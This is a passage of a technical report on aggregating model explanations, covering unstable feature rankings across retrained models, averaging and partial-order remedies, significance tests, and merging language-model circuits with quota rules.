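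One of their models predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The number of prior convictions mattered much more for a group consisting largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. The model's accuracy was only about 1% lower for this group. The difference in the feature's importance does not prove unfairness, but it gave the researchers a reason to investigate. Training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and cut the false positive rate by 7.5%.

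Automatic methods still depend on people's choices. Users of *CohEx* choose roughly how many groups they want. The groups also varied a lot between runs in its tests. *CohEx* scored between 33% and 44% on an index where 100% means identical groupings and 0% means no more agreement than chance. A tree-based method scored 100% on two of the three datasets. An applicant could therefore be in a group where postcode matters in one report and in a different group in the next, even though the model has not changed.

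Herbinger and colleagues worked with 1,000 data points and required at least 20 in each region. A group that made up 1% of the data would have had about 10 members, too few to form a region. These settings help keep the regions readable and the estimates stable, but they also determine which effects a report can show. Regions are most useful when effects change abruptly. If postcode gradually matters more as income rises, the report may need many regions to describe that change.

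An algorithm that groups people by their explanations won't necessarily find the groups that the law protects. An auditor can specify those groups before seeing any attributions, then search for others and check the results on new data. Specifying groups in advance matters most when the developer would otherwise choose them, because a party that controls the model or the data can deceive auditors who rely on aggregate attributions.

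## Does the global ranking survive retraining?

Suppose the bank replaces income with two features, each applicant's salary and the monthly deposits into their account. These features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines the other. Models that rely mostly on salary, mostly on deposits or equally on both can therefore make almost the same predictions. All such models belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well on the same task. Training selects one member of this set, partly by chance.

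Four training runs that differ only in their random seed might give these global scores under the mean absolute rule:

| Run | Salary | Deposits | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |

The bank deploys the model from run 1, in which salary ranks first. In run 2, salary ranks third.

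### Why no ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues consider three requirements for a ranking of features:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same whichever model one explains.
- Complete: the ranking puts one of any two features above the other, without ties or gaps.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two good models order a pair of features in opposite ways. A complete ranking must put either salary or deposits higher, and a stable one must keep that order for both models. If it puts salary higher, it is not faithful to run 2's model, which gives deposits the higher score. If it puts deposits higher, it is not faithful to run 1's model.

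Under this definition, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, because a faithful ranking must put salary above deposits for run 1 and below deposits for run 2. Giving up completeness helps only if faithfulness is weakened to mean that the ranking never contradicts a model's order. A ranking that leaves salary and deposits unordered is then both faithful and stable.

The theorem resembles Arrow's but is much simpler. Arrow's conditions conflict even though the result may depend on all the ballots and disagree with some voters. Here the ranking has to agree with every model, so a single disagreement between models creates a conflict. The conflict also arises with only two features, whereas majority voting satisfies Arrow's conditions when there are two alternatives. Caraker and colleagues looked for a more general theorem covering both results and concluded that only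 a trivial one does.

The proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Its only assumption is that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, and such models are easy to find. If salary and deposits play the same role in the data, swapping them inside any model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. If the training method also treats them alike, each order occurs in half of the models, so any fixed order of the two features is wrong for the other half.

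### How boosted trees pick a favourite

Gradient boosting, a common way to train tree ensembles, builds trees one after another, and each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on salary, it accounts for some of the signal that salary and deposits share, so later trees are less likely to use deposits.

Caraker and colleagues turn this into a formula. If the two features have correlation $\rho$, salary leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of deposits unexplained. They assume that the numbers of splits on salary and deposits are in the ratio $1$ to $1-\rho^2$, and that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. It follows that

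$$\frac{\text{score of the first feature used}}{\text{score of the other}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, salary would get 84% of the splits and 5.3 times the score of deposits. Lean confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions, but it can't confirm that boosted trees satisfy them. Caraker and colleagues also counted the splits in real ensembles, with trees between 1 and 10 levels deep:

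| Correlation | Ratio from the formula | Measured ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.19 to 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.24 to 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.30 to 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 1.32 to 2.62 |

The formula greatly overstates the imbalance at high correlations. For trees with a single split, multiplying $\rho^2$ by about 0.6 makes it fit well, partly because a single split captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. The correction doesn't work for the deepest trees, whose ratio is above 2 even at low correlations.

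The ratio differs for other types of model. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one of several collinear features and drop the rest, which makes the ratio infinite. Random forests train their trees independently, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

If early splits give a feature a lasting advantage, a longer sequence of trees should make rankings less reproducible. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) tested this on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 within groups of features. The average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for the best of 30 ordinary models, and 0.976 or more for averages over separately trained models. The large model was also the least stable when the features were uncorrelated,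 and it predicted worse than the others, so collinearity can't be the only reason its rankings were less reproducible.

### How often does the order change?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They define the flip rate of a pair of features as the share of models that rank the two in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%.

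A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, including a pair in which both are unimportant, so the figure does not mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable, which partly explains why the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate, because with 20 models the survey often misses a pair whose true flip rate is 10%. But the survey can also overestimate instability, since by their calculation a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the pairs vary independently, a dataset with ten such pairs would have a 54% chance of counting as unstable.

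Two highly correlated features can still keep a stable order across retrainings. In a breast-cancer dataset, perimeter and area, two measures of tumour size, had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In a dataset of LendingClub loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. The flip rate depends on how the average gap between the two scores, $\Delta$, compares with the gap's standard deviation across retrainings, $\sigma$. If the gap is normally distributed, the flip rate is $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% when $\Delta = 0$ and 16% when $\Delta = \sigma$.

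### Averaging the scores

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average global scores over many retrained models, and they recommend at least 25. They call the method DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, and report features as tied when their averages do not differ significantly. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, this lowered the average flip rate within groups of correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%.

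The number of models that must be averaged to bring the flip rate down to 5% depends on the pair of features. The formula gives about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, which is 120 for perimeter and area. With 25 models, the averages for perimeter and area still flipped order 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report a flip rate of zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they could compute only one such average.

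In the bank's example, DASH ties salary with deposits, as intended. But debt has the highest average even though it doesn't come first in any run. Its lead over salary is not significant with four runs, but it would be with 100 runs in the same proportions, and DASH would then rank debt first.

This happens because averaging splits the credit between salary and deposits, much as the Shapley value splits it between duplicated features. If their attributions have the same sign for every applicant, their combined score is 8 in every run, well ahead of debt. A report that treats them as one group is therefore stable and agrees with all four models. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting a group's total and warning that the order inside the group is unreliable.

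### Averaging the models

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker and colleagues average the attribution tables cell by cell before taking absolute values. Taking absolute values first can give different scores. If one model gives an applicant's salary an attribution of +4 and another gives it −4, averaging first gives 0, whereas taking absolute values first gives 4.

SHAP values are linear in the model, so averaging several models' attribution tables cell by cell gives the same table as explaining a single model that averages their predictions, provided that the output scale and the reference population stay the same.

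For other measures, averaging models before computing importance can give a different result from averaging their importance scores, and *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) argues for averaging the models first. LOCO, one of the measures it studies, is the rise in prediction error when a model is retrained without a feature. Suppose the true outcome is 5 and two models predict 4 and 6. Each has a squared error of 1, so their average error is 1, but their average prediction is 5, which has no error. Averaging importance scores reduces random variation but leaves each model's prediction error in the result, whereas averaging predictions first removes some of that error.

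On three artificial datasets, LOCO and SAGE scores were more accurate when the models were averaged before scoring than when each model was scored separately and the scores averaged. Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. An average of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model. The averaged model's LOCO scores highlighted two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, whereas averaging the ten models' separate scores gave error bars that largely overlapped zero. The order of averaging made little difference for measures that disturb a feature and rerun the same model, because most of the model's own error cancels out.

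Caraker and colleagues dispute the advice to explain one large ensemble because the one they tested was unstable. But that ensemble was a single boosted model with 2,000 trees, each built on the errors of the previous ones. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging separately trained models, the same approach that makes DASH stable.

### Keeping only what the models agree on

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) rank one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees. The result is a partial order, which may leave some pairs unordered. For the bank's four models, it puts salary, deposits and debt above postcode but does not rank those three against each other. Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in their partial orders also holds in the rankings that existing methods produce, so the partial order removes doubtful claims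 without adding new ones.

The drawback is that a relation is removed if it fails in even one good model, however many others it holds in. The result therefore depends on how much worse than the best model a "good" model may be, and allowing weaker models can only remove relations. Checking a handful of retrained models also doesn't show that a relation holds across the whole Rashomon set. Laberge and colleagues apply the method to additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, where working with the full set is feasible.

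Partial orders have a technical advantage over ties based on a significance test. If all models rank A above B and B above C, they all rank A above C. With a significance test, A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A ranks significantly above C, so the ties may not form consistent groups.

*Addressing the Rashomon Effect through ranking aggregation* (Sessa, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2025) treats the models as voters and merges their rankings into a consensus. The paper reports that this consensus comes closer to the process that generated the data. Voting requires less agreement among the models than a partial order does, but it brings back the problems of merging rankings, including majority cycles. In the bank's example, salary, deposits and debt tie under Borda's rule with 8 points each.

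The usual argument for Kemeny's rule is that it recovers a true ranking from noisy copies. This argument is stronger for rankings from different models than for rankings from different applicants, because training runs on the same data differ by chance. But if salary and deposits play the same role in the data, there is no true order between them to recover.

### What if only one model is in use?

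The main objection to all these remedies is that an overseer may be responsible for one deployed model. Run 1's model decides who gets a loan and relies far more on salary than on deposits, so an error in the salary field could change a decision when a similar error in deposits would not. Reporting a score of 4 for each hides this difference, because the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a fixed ranking, and for debugging a deployed model they suggest reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

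Their conclusion about fairness audits is less careful. They argue that if a proxy for a protected characteristic is collinear with a harmless feature of similar importance, auditing a single model is no better than a coin toss. They add that the result depends on the random seed rather than on the model's actual reliance on the proxy. But changing the seed changes the model, and the new model may really rely less on the proxy. An audit of the deployed model can therefore be correct about that model, even though it can't predict what an audit of a retrained model would find.

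A bank that retrains every month could mistake random variation for an effect of new data or a new design unless it knows how much scores vary between seeds. Retraining also lets developers manipulate the ranking. If each order is equally likely, a developer who wants a sensitive feature to rank below a collinear one needs only two training runs on average. Comparing the deployed model's ranking with an average over many seeds could reveal this, so an overseer has a reason to ask for both.

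The bank could also deploy the average of its models. The explanation of the averaged model would then describe the system that makes the decisions, and would change less from one retraining to the next. But every application would have to go through all the models. If the bank keeps a single model, a partial order is the safest remedy, because it can't contradict any model in the Rashomon set, including the deployed one.

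### Testing whether a rank is significant

Even without retraining, a ranking can change because the bank explains only a sample of applicants, or because it estimates SHAP values by random sampling. Caraker and colleagues ran two experiments on the breast-cancer data that help to separate these sources:

- They trained 50 boosted-tree models, each with a new split into training and test patients, and 162 of 435 pairs of features had flip rates above 10%. With one fixed split, so that only the seed changed, the number fell to 102.
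- Across 20 neural networks trained with different seeds, 380 pairs had flip rates above 10%. When they explained one network 20 times with different reference samples, only 47 did.

In the first experiment, changing only the seed still produced almost two thirds as many unstable pairs. In the second, the seed made far more pairs unstable than the choice of reference sample did. For someone who oversees one fixed model, though, sampling is the only source of noise. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) provide tests for it in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. An ordinary comparison would favour the top feature, because a feature is more likely to come first if its estimate happens to be too high. Their test corrects for this by calculating how surprising the feature's lead would be, given that it came first.

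Let the top feature have score $x_1$ and standard error $\sigma_1$, and let another feature have score $x_j$ and standard error $\sigma_j$. If no third feature scores too close to the top one, the p-value simplifies to

$$p=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)\right].$$

The top feature's rank is confirmed at the 5% level if $p$ is at most 0.05 against every other feature. One then tests the second feature against those below it, and continues down the list until a test fails. The chance of any error in the confirmed ranks is at most 5%, even without correcting further for the number of comparisons.

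The bank's original scores were 5 for income, 4.33 for postcode and 4 for debt. If each score has a standard error of 0.2, the p-value for the difference between income and postcode is 0.02, and for income and debt it is below 0.001, which confirms income's first place. The p-value for postcode and debt is 0.24, so their order remains uncertain.

The test assumes that the scores are independent, which is not strictly true when they come from the same applicants. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, it still stayed within its error limit. They also offer a test of whether the top $K$ contains the right features, regardless of order, and two methods that keep sampling until they can confirm the top ranks. One uses a sequential test, because repeating an ordinary test after each sample and stopping at the first success would produce too many false confirmations. The other repeatedly calculates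 how many samples it needs to settle the pairs whose order is still unclear.

None of these tests covers retraining. With enough applicants, they would confirm that salary ranks above deposits in run 1 and that deposits rank above salary in run 2. To test for differences between training runs, Caraker and colleagues compute the gap between two features' scores in each of $M$ models. They then divide the size of the average gap by its standard error:

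$$Z=\frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt M}$$

$\bar d$ is the average gap and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. They treat the pair as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96 and as stable otherwise.

The second half of this rule is too optimistic. A high $Z$ shows that the two averages differ, but one retrained model can still reverse the order. By their own formula, the flip rate is approximately $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt M)$. With 25 models and a $Z$ of 1.96, about 35% of retrainings would reverse an order that had passed the test. To keep the flip rate below 2.5%, $Z$ would have to be at least 9.8. A bank that has trained 25 models can avoid this mistake by counting how many of them rank salary above deposits.

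## What happens when the explanations are circuits inside a language model?

A language model takes in text, which has no fixed columns such as income and debt, so researchers often attribute its output to its internal components. They look for a circuit, the subset of components responsible for a behaviour such as adding two numbers. Many methods average each component's score over a set of prompts and return one circuit for the whole task. Others find a separate circuit for each prompt, so researchers must merge those circuits before they can claim to explain how the model adds numbers in general.

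### From one prompt to a circuit

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each word. Every component reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Any component can therefore influence any later one, so we can draw the model as a graph with components as nodes and influences as edges.

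To see which components matter for the prompt "Compute: 47 + 63 =", researchers also run the model on a similar prompt with different numbers. They replace one component's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measure how much less likely the right answer becomes. This technique, activation patching, takes a separate run for every component, so faster methods estimate all the effects at once. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use two of these methods. EAP-IG gives component $c$ the score

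$$\bigl(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\bigr)\cdot\bar g_c,$$

where $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the component's outputs on the original and the altered prompt. The term $\bar g_c$ is the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to that output, averaged over five points between the two prompts. RelP also multiplies the difference in outputs by a gradient, but computes the gradient with modified rules.

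The scores for one prompt form a row in an attribution table that has one column per component. The prompt's circuit consists of the highest-scoring components, for example the top 10%.

An attribution graph uses smaller units and also shows how they are connected. To build one, researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph's nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words, plus error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to imitate. Each edge's weight measures how much one node contributes directly to another. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) shows such a graph for a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. One feature in the graph promotes French words and is also active in text about the Grand Palais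 in Paris. A prompt about a different building would activate other features, so its graph would have different nodes.

### Quota rules

Li and Subramani merge circuits by keeping every component that appears in at least a share $P$ of them. With $C_1,\dots,C_n$ as the circuits for $n$ prompts, the merged circuit is

$$S_P=\Bigl\{c:\ \frac{\#\{i: c\in C_i\}}{n}\ \ge P\Bigr\}.$$

In voting theory this is a quota rule, with prompts as the voters, though the comparison is this report's own. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) studies such rules for voters who each submit a graph on the same set of nodes. A quota just above one half gives majority rule. A quota of 100% keeps only what all the graphs share, and a quota of one voter keeps everything that appears in any of them.

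They show that quota rules are the only rules that treat all voters alike, never drop an edge because more voters include it, and decide on each edge based only on which voters include it. The first and last properties mean that only the number of voters who include an edge matters. Since more support never hurts, there must be some number at which the rule starts to accept the edge. The same argument works for components, so anyone who decides on each component separately, without favouring any prompt or penalising support, is using a quota rule.

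### Components without the path between them

Suppose the bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications. Component a detects where an applicant lives, and component b makes the summary more negative. Whenever the model uses both, a path connects them. Here are three prompts:

| | Uses a | Uses b | Path from a to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompt 2 | yes | no | no |
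| Prompt 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Majority voting keeps both components but drops the path between them, a combination that occurs on none of the prompts. An overseer who saw only the merged circuit would conclude that the model detects where people live and sometimes writes negative summaries, but that the two are unrelated, even though they are connected on prompt 1.

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to merge yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions. Slavkovik reports that interest in it grew out of a problem in courts with several judges. The plaintiff should win if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds no contract but would have found a breach, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach, but two also rule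 for the defendant. Legal scholars have debated when such a court should vote on the reasons and when on the verdict.

The same choice exists for circuits. Li and Subramani in effect vote on the reasons, because they apply the quota to components and then include every connection the full model has between those components. In the example, this would add the path to the merged circuit, although two of the three prompts don't use it. Voting on the path instead would reject it, but would not determine which of the two components to remove.

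Changing the quotas doesn't help. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and the rule accepts a component if it appears on at least $q$ of them and a path if it appears on at least $p$. If a path appears on exactly $p$ prompts and component a appears only on those, the rule accepts the path and must therefore accept a, so $q\le p$. If a and b each appear on $q$ prompts, the rule accepts both and must therefore accept the path, but a and b may appear together on as few as $2q-100$ prompts, so $p\le 2q-100$. Both conditions hold only if $q$ and $p$ are 100. Requiring unanimity is always consistent, but in the example it leaves the merged circuit empty.

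Real circuits are less strict than this, because two components can matter on the same prompt without influencing each other. If we allow this, the only remaining requirement is that a path never appears without the components at its ends. Using the same quota for components and paths meets this requirement, because every prompt that uses a path also uses both of its components.

### Which properties survive a vote?

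Endriss and Grandi ask which properties the merged graph must have if every voter's graph has them. Majority rule preserves some of these properties. For example, if no voter's graph contains both an edge and its reverse, the merged graph doesn't either, because any two majorities share at least one voter.

Majority rule does not preserve the property that every node has an outgoing edge. Suppose a node is in the circuits for all three prompts but sends its output to a different node in each. None of these edges has a majority, so the merged circuit includes the node without any outgoing edge. Endriss and Grandi also describe rules that decide on all of a node's outgoing edges together, such as keeping those with the most support. That rule would keep all three edges here. It violates independence because whether it keeps one edge depends on the support for the others.

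Their main results concern properties such as transitivity, which means that if x influences y and y influences z, then x influences z. A list of which components influence which others, directly or indirectly, has this property on every prompt. Suppose there are at least three nodes, and a rule accepts edges that every graph contains, rejects edges that none contains, and decides on each edge independently. If the rule always preserves transitivity, it must be an oligarchy, meaning that it accepts an edge between two different nodes exactly when every member of some fixed group of voters includes it. If the rule must also preserve completeness, meaning that any two nodes have an edge in at least one direction, the group has only one member, a dictator. Arrow's theorem is a special case.

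The proof for transitivity calls a set of prompts *winning* if the rule accepts an edge that exactly those prompts contain.

1. Transitivity forces every edge to have the same winning sets. If all prompts contain the edge from y to z, for example, any set that wins for x to y also wins for x to z.
2. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be winning sets. Give the edge from x to y to the prompts in $W_1$, the edge from y to z to those in $W_2$, and the edge from x to z to those in both sets. Each prompt's graph is transitive. The rule accepts the first two edges, so it must accept the third, and the overlap of $W_1$ and $W_2$ is therefore also winning.
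3. By a similar argument, adding prompts to a winning set leaves it winning.
4. By step 2, the overlap of all winning sets is itself winning. It can't be empty, because the rule rejects edges that no prompt contains. The prompts in this overlap are the oligarchy.

The general version of the theorem covers any property that resembles transitivity in two ways. Given certain other edges, including one edge must force the inclusion of a neighbouring one, and two edges together must be able to force a third. The theorem also applies to groupings, such as a division of features into sets that do the same job, because "is in the same group as" is transitive.

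If a rule treats all prompts alike, the oligarchy must contain every prompt, so the quota has to be 100%. But the theorem doesn't apply directly to transformers, because it allows edges in either direction, while a transformer's components influence only later ones. A rule for transformers can therefore have a quota that falls with distance. If a connection across one layer needs 90% of prompts, a connection across two layers can need 80%, because two steps that each appear in at least 90% of prompts must appear together in at least 80%. But the quota falls by ten points with each layer and reaches zero at ten layers, and Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers. If every connection has the same quota, that quota must still be 100% to preserve transitivity.

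Another option is to choose one prompt's graph to represent all of them, such as the graph closest to the majority result. The chosen graph has every property that all the prompts' graphs share. GAM similarly reports the explanation of a group's most central member. The drawback in both cases is that anything peculiar to the chosen example becomes part of the global account.

### What merged circuits contain

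Li and Subramani tested quota rules on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by taking the top 10% of units, then tested the merged circuit on 200 other prompts. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

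They measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the merged circuit. They also measured a specificity gap. This is the fall in a task's accuracy after they disabled its own merged circuit, minus the average fall after they disabled the other tasks' circuits. With a quota of 50%, the results were:

| | Median reuse | Average specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
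| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Prompts for the same task mostly share components but hardly share neurons. Raising the quota lowers reuse of both. For components under EAP-IG, mean reuse fell from 60.8% at a quota of 85% to 38.5% at 100%. For neurons, it was already close to zero at 85%. Requiring unanimity to keep the merged graph consistent would therefore leave an overseer with almost no neurons to examine.

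High reuse of components in Gemma 2 2B mainly shows that almost every prompt's circuit includes almost every MLP block. Under EAP-IG, each prompt's circuit has 24 components, and on average 20 to 24 of them are MLP blocks, depending on the task. The model has only 26 such blocks. Even if 20 of the 26 were picked at random for each prompt, every block would appear in about 77% of the circuits and pass a 50% quota.

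The specificity gaps fit this reading. Disabling a task's component circuit usually did more damage than disabling a random set of the same size and type, so the components matter. But disabling another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as disabling the task's own. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. A merged circuit for addition may therefore consist largely of parts that the model needs for any task.

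The circuit also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

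These results held when the researchers replaced a component's output with its average instead of zero. They may not hold for much larger models or multi-step tasks, which the study did not cover.

### Important features that never reach the quota

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B using these features instead of neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and the specificity gap was about the same.

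The name task shows how a quota can remove the features that matter most. The model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, and has to name the recipient. Half or more of the prompts shared 256 features, but disabling them all left the model's accuracy at 100%. When the researchers disabled each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

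This resembles vote splitting between similar candidates. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each of ten names, and each name appears in a different tenth of the prompts. Every prompt depends on one of these features, but each feature has only 10% support, well below a quota of 50%. Grouping the ten into a single "name" feature before voting would raise support to 100%. Friedman and Song provide a tool that groups features by how they respond to a fixed set of test prompts, but they have not evaluated it. The grouping would strongly affect the merged circuit, just as splitting income into salary and bonus affects the mean absolute rule.

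The opposite error is to assume that a feature matters for a behaviour because it appears on many prompts. Friedman and Song edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looked for features whose role in the attribution graph changed. One feature ranked highly in 4 of 25 edits, all involving French facts. Another ranked highly in 12 edits that had little in common, but it was in the layers that the editing method rewrites, so it probably reflects the editing. Requiring features to rank highly in a minimum number of edits, even a low one, would keep this feature and drop the French one. Comparing how often a feature appears for one behaviour with how often it appears for others gives better evidence than the count alone.

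### A shared core among different graphs

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for a core of features that many attribution graphs share. Their graphs explain the score of a linear probe instead of the model's next word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's internal activity. They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, with 100 prompts for each. The graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

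Some of this difference follows from how the researchers chose the features. A feature active on only one or two of 100 prompts can't do much to predict scores across them all, so the best predictors are bound to be fairly common. A shared feature may also have little to do with the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues think it detects the type of text. A reasoning feature was more specific. It appeared on 71 reasoning prompts and on none of the prompts that only required recall. But it responds to choices such as "formal or casual", so it may detect how a question is phrased rather than the reasoning itself.

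The study also shows that the graph depends on which output one explains. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, disabling the features that appeared only in the probe's graphs lowered the average probe score from 103 to 41 without changing the next word on any prompt. Disabling those that appeared only in the next-word graphs changed the next word on every prompt but left the score at 102. A merged account of how a model chooses its words could therefore entirely miss the features an overseer would need to see to know whether the model recognises toxic text.

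### Using sizes instead of votes

A quota rule ignores how strongly a prompt uses a feature, once the feature is in the circuit. Friedman and Song instead pool sizes. To avoid depending on one wording, they describe a way to combine an edit's effects over several phrasings of the same fact:

1. For each phrasing, add up a feature's scores over all word positions. Positions differ between phrasings, but features do not.
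2. Divide by the median score for that phrasing.
3. Discard any feature that becomes more active on some phrasings and less active on others.
4. Combine the remaining scores with a power mean.

With an exponent of ½, they call the result "breadth", and with an exponent of 2, "peak". Suppose feature A scores 4 on each of four phrasings, while feature B scores 16 on one phrasing and 0 on the others:

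| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth (exponent ½) | 4 | 1 |
| Peak (exponent 2) | 4 | 8 |

As with the bank's features, the exponent determines whether consistent effects or large ones count for more. Reporting both scores is better than choosing one, because a large difference between them shows that a feature matters only for certain phrasings.

The other steps have side effects. Dividing by the median puts the phrasings on a common scale, but then the order of two features can depend on the scores of all the others, as it did when the bank divided each row by its total. Discarding features with mixed directions means that a single phrasing can eliminate a feature. If a feature's measured direction is wrong 5% of the time, independently for each phrasing, the feature has only about a 60% chance of being kept after ten phrasings. Friedman and Song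 released this method without testing it, so nobody knows yet whether breadth or peak identifies the more important features.

### Does a global score describe individual prompts?

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares local and global SHAP values with the effects of disabling features. The study uses movie reviews, the small language model GPT-2 and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. The SHAP values explain a probe that predicts whether a review is positive. To measure a feature's real effect, the researchers disabled it and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

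For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local values and the 20 with the largest global values. They then calculated how well each set of values agreed with the measured effects, both in size and in direction. For a linear probe, the average rank correlations were:

| Features compared | Measure | Local SHAP | Global SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | Size | 0.41 | −0.27 |
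| Active candidates only | Size | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| All candidates | Direction | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Active candidates only | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |

Much of the large apparent advantage of local values comes from inactive features. Disabling a feature that is already inactive has no effect, and many features with high global scores are inactive on any given sentence. Among active features, local values were no longer better on the size of the effect. When the probe was a small neural network, global values did significantly better on size, with a correlation of 0.37 compared to 0.08 for local values. Local values were still better on the direction of the effect for both probes.

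The paper concludes that averaging destroys information about direction. This is true of the global score it uses, but that score is the average of signed SHAP values, which is zero over a whole population. The 2,000 sentences explained and the 100 used to fill in missing features are random samples of the same reviews, so for the linear probe a feature's score differs from zero only by chance, and its sign is random. The size of the score is still somewhat informative because chance differences tend to be larger for features with large weights and variable activity.

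A global score can indicate the direction of a feature's effect if it doesn't average signed values. In another experiment, the researchers increased each of 116 features instead of disabling it. The probe's weights, which are also a single global number per feature, had a correlation of 0.41 with that direction, while the correlation for global SHAP was close to zero.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew which features should change. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP distinguished the features that changed from random ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to detect. If so, a quota or an average over prompts could miss an effect that is large in total.

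### Parts that can be combined safely

Combining ordinary circuits by taking the union of their components is risky, because a component needed on one prompt may interfere on another. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by using different units, splitting a model's weights into many small parts that add up to the original weights. On each input, a few parts should be enough to reproduce the output, regardless of which others are also switched on. During training, the method searches for the combinations of unneeded parts that do the most harm when removed, and adjusts the parts to reduce that harm.

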